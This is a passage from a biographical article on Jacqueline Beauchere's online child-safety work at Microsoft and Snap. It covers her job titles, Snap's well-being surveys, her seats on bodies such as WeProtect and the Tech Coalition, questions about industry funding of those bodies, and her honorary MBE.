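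The new title was in use by 16 October 2019, when a blogger who recommended the post on oversharing credited it to Microsoft's "Global Digital Safety Advocate". The UK Safer Internet Centre's website also gives Beauchere that title above an undated statement, which is probably from February 2020 because she mentions the release of the fourth Digital Civility Index. Denver7, a local television station, used the title again in its report on the 2020 survey, *Thanks to teenagers, we were nicer to each other online in 2020*.

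In September 2021, however, Axios' *Snap hires first Global Head of Platform Safety* called Beauchere the "current chief online safety officer at Microsoft". This was probably an error, and an easy one to make because she was better known by the older title. Her World Economic Forum biography also mentions only the older title.

The effect of the change on her work is less clear. She told Denver7 that her job included advocating online safety to governments, which she had also done as Chief Online Safety Officer. Gregoire's biography describes her as responsible for Microsoft's "company-wide digital safety strategy", which closely resembles the policy side of Beauchere's former role. Microsoft may have divided the job, giving the strategy to Gregoire and leaving the research and public advocacy to Beauchere. The timing fits, but no source says that Gregoire replaced her. The two certainly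 worked at Microsoft at the same time, since Gregoire signed a post for the company as Chief Digital Safety Officer in December 2020, seven months before Beauchere's last post. GeekWire reported that Microsoft promoted Mike Jackson, one of its lawyers, to the same position in 2026.

### Snap

Snap announced on 15 September 2021 that it had hired Beauchere as its first Global Head of Platform Safety. She left Microsoft sometime between her last post there, on 19 July, and her start at Snap in September, but the exact date is not public. Axios wrote that she would "oversee" all of Snapchat's safety efforts. Reuters described a narrower role, in which she would represent the company's safety work to regulators and lawmakers and help advise on new policies. Beauchere also wrote of "advising on" policies, tools and features. She reported to Jennifer Stout, the vice president of global policy.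 As at Microsoft, she had a say in the product, but it is not clear that she had the final decision.

In her first months Beauchere defended the app's design, writing that two people had to accept each other as friends before they could message directly and that strangers would find it hard to reach a particular teenager. Regulators have since questioned how well such protections work. In March 2026 the European Commission announced formal proceedings over possible exposure of minors to grooming, criminal recruitment and information about drug sales (*Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*, 2026).

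She also returned to survey research. Snap's Digital Well-Being Index, which began in 2022, covers people aged 13 to 24 in Australia, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asks about all online services, not just Snapchat. Respondents rate their agreement with 20 statements about their last three months online, including one about whether friends listen to them. The answers produce a score from 0 to 100, and this time a higher score is better. In Snap's *New research* (2026), Beauchere reported a score of 64 for 2025, up one point from the year before. The survey had 9,037 respondents, including parents of teenagers.

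Unlike the Microsoft index, the new index measures well-being separately from risk. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of young people who had encountered an online risk rose from 76 to 81 percent. A count of people exposed to risk would have shown only this increase, but Snap could also report that more young people were "Flourishing". Three-quarters of that group were deeply involved with social media, compared with one-quarter of those who were "Struggling". This is a welcome result for a social media company, but it cannot show that social media made anyone happier, because young people who already have good friends may enjoy it more. Snap's *Why AI literacy is the new safety imperative*, published in August 2026, presents the first findings from the fifth and final survey and links them to the rapid spread of generative AI. The full results are due in February 2027.

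## Board seats, advisory roles and the MBE

Beauchere has held seats at eight outside bodies on behalf of Microsoft, Snap or the technology industry. Four work mainly against the sexual abuse of children online. Some seats give her a vote on how the body is run, and others are only advisory.

Most of the evidence comes from short biographies, which can stay online unchanged long after a seat has ended. Their wording gives some clues to when they were written. The Family Online Safety Institute's earlier biography very probably dates from 2016, because it says Beauchere had spent more than 16 years at Microsoft, which she joined in December 1999, and uses a name that the WePROTECT campaign had adopted by July 2016. The institute's recent biography most likely dates from 2023 or later, because it describes a seat she held for Snap in 2022 as a past role.

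| Body | Role | Earliest evidence | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Alliance | Vice chair, later chair, for Microsoft | Late 2012 | 2016; over by September 2021 |
| WeProtect Global Alliance | Board member for the technology industry | March 2015 | June 2026 |
| Family Online Safety Institute | Board member for Microsoft | 2016 | 2016; over by September 2021 |
| INHOPE | Adviser for Microsoft, then Snap | 2016 | Probably 2023 or later |
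| Tech Coalition | Board member for Microsoft, then board secretary for Snap | 2016 | 2026 |
| Power of Zero | Steering committee member | March 2019 (Microsoft's seat) | Probably 2023 or later |
| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism | Representative of Microsoft | 2021 | Over when she left Microsoft in 2021 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Funding Council member for Snap | Probably 2023 or later | The same biography |

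### The National Cyber Security Alliance

Beauchere's earliest known board seat was at the National Cyber Security Alliance, the non-profit that helped organise STOP. THINK. CONNECT. When Microsoft named her Chief Online Safety Officer, SecurityWeek reported that she would probably stay on as the alliance's vice chair. She was still vice chair in late 2013, according to a ConnectSafely biography, and was chair by 2016.

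The board's seats go to companies. In March 2019, the National Cyber Security Alliance (2019) announced that "three new companies" had joined the board: Cofense, Infosec and Mimecast. Beauchere represented Microsoft on it and had left by September 2021, according to exchange4media's *Snap Inc appoints Jacqueline Beauchere as first Global Head of Platform Safety* (2021).

This was a governing role, which affects how much weight to give her own writing. When she praised STOP. THINK. CONNECT. in 2014, she had recently been an officer of one of its organisers, and probably still was.

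### Representing an industry at WePROTECT

David Cameron launched WePROTECT in 2014 to stop child sexual abuse material spreading online, and more than 50 countries took part in its first summit that December. Beauchere joined its International Advisory Board by invitation in March 2015. She wrote in *Expert*, a June 2015 Microsoft post, that Ernie Allen, former head of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, chaired the board. The technology industry, the INHOPE hotlines, charities, law enforcement and the US government each had one member.

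Beauchere therefore represented the industry while working for one company in it. In her posts, she does not explain how she gathered other companies' views or whether those companies had any say in choosing her.

She wrote two posts about the second summit, held in Abu Dhabi on 16 and 17 November 2015. The first was mostly about her employer. In it, Microsoft (2015) announced a guidebook for its foreign subsidiaries, which were to help governments set up national programmes for children's online safety. The guidebook covered research into children's habits, public awareness, teaching in schools, law, and work with companies and charities.

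The second post, Microsoft's *WePROTECT says worldwide effort needed to help stop child sexual abuse material* (2015), came out a week later. In it, Beauchere, who had addressed the summit as industry's representative, set out what companies and governments should keep in mind. She mainly argued that child sexual abuse material is unlike anything else online. It is illegal on its face and everyone condemns it, so companies and governments should "ring-fence" it and refuse to compare it with other vile content. She thought persuading more companies to act might depend on this.

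She did not explain the connection, but a likely reason is that a company may be more willing to search for abuse images if doing so does not commit it to searching for insults or extremist speech, which countries define differently. Reviewers also need context to judge hate speech, but not to judge a confirmed image of abuse. The argument suited the industry too, because it limited what governments could later demand.

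She asked companies to do more about abuse material itself by continuing to invent tools, reporting offenders to the authorities and building a "digital blockade" against them. She also wanted everyone involved to care less about activity and "credit" and more about results, though she proposed no target or deadline for judging them.

By July 2016 WePROTECT and a similar alliance led by the US Department of Justice and the European Commission had merged to form the WePROTECT Global Alliance. In Microsoft's *WePROTECT Global Alliance releases strategy to end child sexual abuse online* (2016), Beauchere said she expected it to take years, and most likely decades, "to even noticeably limit" the availability of abuse images. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had received 4.4 million reports in 2015, compared with 3.1 million in the previous 17 years combined. Better detection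 by companies presumably explains part of that rise, so the reports do not directly measure how much material was in circulation.

The alliance, which now spells its name WeProtect, has been an independent international institution since April 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Iain Drennan*, a biography of its executive director. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Governance* describes the Global Policy Board's task as providing "expertise and advice" to monitor and guide the alliance. The seat is also partly a governing one, since members approved the next year's budget and adopted a three-year strategy at their December 2025 meeting (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2025).

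The alliance listed Beauchere as a board member when it last updated its list, on 26 June 2026. The list is better evidence than a biography because it is dated. She kept the seat when she moved from Microsoft to Snap, which makes sense if the seat belongs to the industry rather than to an employer. Emily Cashman Kirstein, a child safety manager at Google, is now also on the board.

According to WeProtect Global Alliance's *The private sector’s role in protecting children online*, Beauchere also chairs the alliance's Private Sector Reference Group, which meets twice a year to discuss common problems and share companies' expertise with the alliance. The group gives other companies a regular way to reach their representative, something she did not mention in 2015.

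### The Family Online Safety Institute, INHOPE and the Tech Coalition

The 2016 biography lists three more seats that Beauchere held for Microsoft. One was on the board of the Family Online Safety Institute. The date she joined is unknown, so she may already have been on the board when Balkam interviewed her in 2014. She had left by September 2021.

Beauchere has had only an advisory role at INHOPE, a network of hotlines where the public can anonymously report illegal material, chiefly child sexual abuse material. In 2022 it had 50 hotlines in 46 countries. She represented Microsoft on its Advisory Board, and later Snap. In May 2022, eight months after she moved from Microsoft to Snap, INHOPE announced that Snap would begin funding it every year. The announcement did not give the amount. It included a statement from Beauchere about Snap's commitment to safety and praise from an INHOPE manager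 for the company's "proactive effort".

The Technology Coalition, now usually called the Tech Coalition, is an alliance of companies against child sexual exploitation. It began in 2005 or 2006 as an informal group of safety staff from different companies who met off the record after work. Its board is made up of people from the companies and has authority over major decisions. In 2026, for example, the Tech Coalition announced that the board had chosen Erin Saltman as the next chief executive.

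The World Economic Forum's biography of Beauchere lists her seat on the Tech Coalition's board as current, while the Family Online Safety Institute's recent biography lists it as past. The coalition's own lists show how each could have been correct at some point. Her seat for Microsoft had ended by September 2021, but Tech Coalition's *2022 Annual Report* names her as board secretary, this time for Snap. The board that the Tech Coalition announced for 2023 included nobody from Snap. By June 2025 the secretary was Viraj Doshi, a platform safety lead at Snap, according to Tech Coalition's *Board of Directors*.

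A more recent Tech Coalition page lists Beauchere as secretary again. The page must date from 2026, because it shows Mike Jackson as Microsoft's Chief Digital Safety Officer, a job he got that year.

The World Economic Forum's biography closely resembles one that Advertising Week used for an event in 2022, and probably dates from about the same time. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography is probably later, since it lists a seat at the Internet Watch Foundation that the other two don't. It could conceivably date from late 2021, between her terms for Microsoft and Snap, but either way it is now out of date on the Tech Coalition.

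There is no record of what Beauchere personally did as secretary. During her 2022 term, the coalition ran a trial in which Google and Meta made new digital fingerprints of more than 220,000 known abuse videos. Companies use such fingerprints to recognise copies, but their systems were incompatible, so one company could not always use another's list. With the new fingerprints, both companies found videos on their services that they had missed. Snap also sponsored a two-day meeting at its Seattle offices, where more than 60 engineers and other specialists from 12 companies worked on detection and reporting.

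### Power of Zero, counter-terrorism and the Internet Watch Foundation

Power of Zero is a campaign to teach young children to be kind and resilient online. It grew out of a two-day workshop in London in March 2017, where the anti-bullying group NoBully and UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, met teachers, companies and non-profits from nine countries. Microsoft (2017) announced the next month that it had joined them. The campaign had its present name by October 2018, when UNESCO, Microsoft, Hasbro, Facebook and AT&T jointly announced it, according to Business Wire's *Leaders in Corporate Social Impact, Tech and Education Join No Bully*.

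Beauchere spoke for Microsoft on a panel at the launch of the Power of Zero campaign. She wrote in Microsoft's *‘Power of Zero’ campaign launches, promoting digital civility and positive online behaviors* (2019) that all four companies on the panel were members of the campaign's steering committee. She was on the committee herself by September 2021 and stayed after joining Snap. A steering committee normally guides a campaign's plans, but this one's exact powers are not public.

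Less is known about her work with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. She represented Microsoft there, but her biographies do not mention a board seat or any dates. The forum's best-known project is a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Companies were already using this method on child abuse images, so the database to some extent treats the two kinds of material alike, a comparison Beauchere had wanted companies to refuse in 2015. She does not appear to have written about this tension.

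Her newest known seat is on the Funding Council of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed. Companies that fund the charity can apply to join the council, and existing members vote on the applications. The council advises on policy, maintains the members' code of practice and supplies three industry trustees to the charity's board. Beauchere represents Snap on the council, but none of the evidence suggests she is a trustee.

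### Company money

Companies pay for much of this work. Snap has funded INHOPE, and Microsoft wrote in *‘Power of Zero’ campaign promotes healthy online behaviors from early ages* that it supported Power of Zero "both strategically and financially". WeProtect charges no compulsory fees but encourages voluntary contributions, and in December 2025 it was looking for more donors among governments, foundations and companies.

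The risk is that a body will be lenient with the companies that fund it or sit on its board. The clearest published challenge to such an arrangement is old and concerns the Internet Watch Foundation. The Register (2006) reported that a forthcoming review would recommend reconsidering the Funding Council's role. The review also favoured regular checks, possibly with an "independent element", on the code of practice that set the rules for taking down content. At the time, the council had three of the board's 13 seats.

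The foundation now answers that the council is independent and "has no control over IWF governance" (Internet Watch Foundation, *Funding Council*). It also says that its board, which has an independent chair and six independent trustees, must approve all its policies. Independent members therefore hold a majority, but industry still has three seats on a board that has shrunk to 11, and the council still writes the code.

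The Tech Coalition has no such outside majority, since only companies can join. Its chief executive at the time, Sean Litton, told interviewer Lissa Harris that this was its main strength. Members meet under a non-disclosure agreement, which he said gave them a safe place to "genuinely come together". This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether members do enough.

The coalition has responded by encouraging its members to publish reports on their child safety work, following a voluntary framework called Trust. At the end of 2022, when Beauchere was secretary, 12 of the 31 members said their reports fully matched the framework, nine said theirs matched it partly or not at all, and ten said they had no report yet.

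### The MBE

In 2021 the British government made Beauchere an honorary Member of the Order of the British Empire (MBE). Its list, *Honorary awards to foreign nationals in 2021*, cites her "services to security and child protection". The list gives no month, but Snap's announcement of 15 September 2021 and her later biographies date the award to August.

Snap said the MBE recognised her decades of work protecting children online and her more recent work against terrorism and violent extremism, mainly through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The latter would account for the word "security" in the citation. The official list gives her title as Microsoft's Chief Online Safety Officer, although it had very probably changed two years earlier.

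Honorary British awards are for foreign and Commonwealth nationals who have made "an outstanding contribution to the UK", according to *Honorary British awards to foreign nationals 2021* (2021). Beauchere's clearest connection with Britain was WePROTECT, whose chair, Ernie Allen, received a higher honour, an honorary OBE, the same year. Her MBE is good evidence that the British government valued her help, but weaker evidence of what her work achieved, because she had sat since 2015 on the board of WePROTECT, which that government had started.
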